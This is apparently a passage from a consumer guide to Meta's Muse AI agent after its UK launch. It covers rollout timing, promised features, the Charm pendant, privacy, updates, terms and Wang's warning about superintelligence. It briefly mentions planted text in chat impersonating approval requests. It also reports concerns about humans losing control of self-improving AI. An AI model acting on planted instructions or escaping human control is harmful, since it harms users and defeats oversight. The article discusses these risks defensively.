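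None of the seven countries is in the EU. People in Northern Ireland can use Muse because the launch covers the whole UK, but it is unclear when people in the Republic of Ireland will be able to. It is also unclear whether Muse works normally for British users visiting Dublin, so it is risky for travellers to rely on it as their only way to find a hotel booking.

Meta's earlier products give a rough idea of how long the EU might wait for Muse. Threads, its text-based social network, opened in Britain in July 2023 and in the EU that December. Meta AI reached Britain in October 2024 and the EU the following March, with fewer features at first. Both gaps were a little over five months. The same gap would bring Muse to the EU around the start of May 2027, but two cases are too few for a reliable forecast.

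Data protection could affect the timing, though that is a guess about Meta's reasons. The Irish regulator that supervises Meta has just objected to companies training AI on private messages that agents extract. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported in October that Meta hadn't yet said whether it would publish the weights of Muse Wonder. That choice affects Meta's filings in Europe, since EU law excuses the makers of some freely available models from part of the paperwork. It doesn't explain the agent's absence, because Muse launched with a different model, Muse Spark.

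### What Meta has promised next

In its September launch post, Meta made several promises that readers can now check. The table also includes PayPal and the Charm, a pendant with Muse built in, which came later that month.

| Next step | Timing given in September | Position at the UK launch |
|---|---|---|
| Shop Pay | Soon | Available at supported shops |
| AI glasses | Soon | Due in the months ahead |
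| PayPal | In development | Soon |
| 1Password logins | Soon | Unclear |
| Muse Confidential VM | Later this year | Unclear |
| Charm pendant | Shown on 23 September | Unclear |

The wait for features promised "soon" has varied. Shop Pay was ready by the UK launch, but PayPal was still to come. The glasses were also due "soon", but eleven weeks later they were due in the months ahead. It is therefore risky to choose a subscription or a pair of glasses on the assumption that a feature will arrive by a particular date.

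The Confidential VM is the firmest commitment in the table because Meta gave it a deadline, the end of 2026. Only the user will hold the key, so someone who wants help with medical letters but doesn't want Meta to be able to read them has good reason to wait for it. They may also want to find out what happens if they lose the key, since with this kind of encryption the company usually can't recover the data.

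Meta doesn't fully control the timing of two other changes, because British banking features may need licences and PayPal has to be ready for the British version.

Some of what Meta's leaders have said about Muse is better read as hope than as a promise users can hold the company to. In September, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, explained on X why he was building it. *Muse’s mission* (Reece, 2026) quotes the opening, in which Wang writes that people want to spend more time with their families, eat healthier food or open a bakery, but rarely get to express these dreams. Reece found the post "almost shockingly personal" by Meta's standards.

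At Meta Connect, the company's annual conference, Zuckerberg said that Meta expected to profit from Muse over time by "taking a small fee from transactions". Reece thinks charging fees avoids some of the problems of advertising, which rewards a company for holding people's attention, but makes privacy even more important. It also gives Meta a reason to put new ways of paying ahead of other improvements, such as better reminders.

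### Muse on glasses and a pendant

Meta already sells AI glasses, so adding Muse would give their owners another way to talk to it. The Charm is a new device that The Week describes as palm-sized and always on.

A wearable device could make Muse much better at short requests, such as ordering more rice while cooking without having to find a phone. Approving the purchase is harder. It is unclear whether the Charm has a screen that could show a basket, and a spoken "two bags of rice, £6.50" leaves out the delivery address. For anything expensive or difficult to return, it is safer to check the order on a phone or computer before approving it.

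An always-on device may also record people who never chose to use Muse. A friend who tells a Muse user about a diagnosis over coffee would be in the same position as one who emails it, except that the friend may not have expected a record. How serious this is depends on what the Charm records and how long Meta keeps it, both of which are unclear.

Reece Rogers, who tried Muse for Wired, already had doubts about the app. In a passage quoted by The Week, he called its web browsing "genuinely impressive" but wondered whether the app was "more obsessed with collecting data about me" than with helping. The more he used Muse, the more each exchange felt to him like a reason to upload something else. This is one reviewer's impression, and Meta advertises that Muse remembers people's preferences. Still, an always-on microphone would make it harder for users to notice how much they share.

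### How Meta announces changes

Meta announces new countries on its newsroom site, where Australia and the UK each got a post. Other news has come from Zuckerberg, who explained the transaction fees on stage and showed the Charm at the same event, and from Wang, who posted on X. Reece saved a copy of Wang's September post elsewhere because X keeps restricting access to posts.

A British user who reads only the app's release notes could therefore miss an important change. Meta's newsroom is the best place to check whether a feature has officially reached the UK. For permissions, the app's settings are better evidence than an announcement, because Meta may release a feature gradually or in one country first. Asking Muse what has changed is less reliable, since a language model doesn't automatically have information about updates to the software around it.

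### Why a review goes out of date

Each review of Muse describes the version available when the reviewer tested it. The BBC's technology editor used it before the UK launch, and Tan's enthusiastic review is from September. If Meta updated Muse every week, and a reviewer tested it for two weeks and published a week later, readers would have a version three updates newer than the one the reviewer started with.

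Changes by other companies can also make a review of Muse out of date. A review describing an Amazon purchase in Muse's first few days would have been accurate at the time, but Amazon had blocked the agent by 20 September. Apple's macOS update in November changed what Muse could read on a Mac. A useful review should therefore state the test dates, country, device and connected accounts.

It is also hard to tell whether an update has made Muse more reliable. If Muse completes eight out of ten errands before an update and nine out of ten after, the difference could easily be luck. To reliably detect an improvement from 80% to 90%, a reviewer would need to test each version on about 200 errands. Few people will do that, so it would help if Meta published its own figures.

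An update may have fixed a fault described in a November review, but a user can't assume so. A sensible way to check is to repeat that task with little at stake, for example by having Muse find train tickets and stop before it pays.

Muse's growth also means that a fault in an update that Meta might once have caught among a few thousand people could now reach many more before anyone reports it. ClawBeat estimated that Muse had 642,000 daily users on American phones twelve days after launch. By the end of November, it had 5.2 million daily users, though that figure may include more countries and devices.

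### What to check again after an update

Most updates won't require any action. If a new feature reads, sends or buys something, it's worth taking a few minutes to recheck the sign-up settings and then watch the next task in the live browser view, especially if Muse requests another permission when the user first opens the feature.

Changes to the approval screen matter most. ClawBeat reports that in September, the US version of Muse showed approval requests for important actions on cards outside the chat. This makes it harder for planted text in the chat to pass for a real request. If an update moves or redesigns the cards, users will have to relearn what a real request looks like. Until they do, it is safer for them to refuse anything unexpected and check the activity log.

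Sign-up details can change as well. ClawBeat reported that the US version required a payment card even for the free plan. The UK version may differ, but anyone asked for a card should check that they have chosen the free plan.

The terms need a separate check, because a new version can change who pays for a mistake without changing anything on the screen. Users can save a copy when they sign up and another when Meta notifies them of a change, then compare the clauses on refunds, liability, AI training and cancellation. UK consumer law limits how freely a company can rewrite a contract, and the fairness test still applies to the new wording. The Consumer Rights Act also requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality and match its description after an update. Subscribers could rely on that if an update removed something they were paying for, though how much of Muse counts as digital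 content rather than a service may be arguable.

### Wang's warning about superintelligence

On Sunday 22 November, two days before Muse opened in Britain, Wang published an essay on X about AI far more intelligent than people. Levent Alpoge of the AI company Anthropic had just used its Claude model to produce and publish a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Sunil (2026) reports in *'Superintelligence is arriving'* that Wang took this as a sign that AI would become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself.

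Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control under "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly builds better AI without limits, or in a world with AI "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He didn't conclude that a loss of control was certain. He criticised people in the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable, and wrote that a good future was possible but probably required every company to leave the "default path".

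Those passages concern systems far more capable than Muse, which can struggle to finish a train booking. They don't mean that Muse is about to escape its user's control, nor are they a reason to worry less about its present faults, since even an agent that isn't superintelligent can send a private message to the wrong person.

Some readers may still find it odd that Wang, who is in charge of Meta's AI, issued this warning just before the company launched an agent in another country. In a follow-up that Giella quotes, he answered that Meta was investing more in safety every day. He added that Zuckerberg had called on all AI companies, including Meta, to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people rather than to recursive self-improvement. By that reasoning, Muse is part of the safer path because the computing power it uses to help people isn't being used to build more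 advanced AI.

The argument has some force, but the two uses aren't entirely separate, because money from Muse can help pay for more powerful models, which make Muse more useful. According to Sunil, Zuckerberg has also rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a global slowdown. And "the vast majority" of computing power leaves an unspecified share for the kind of research that worries Wang.
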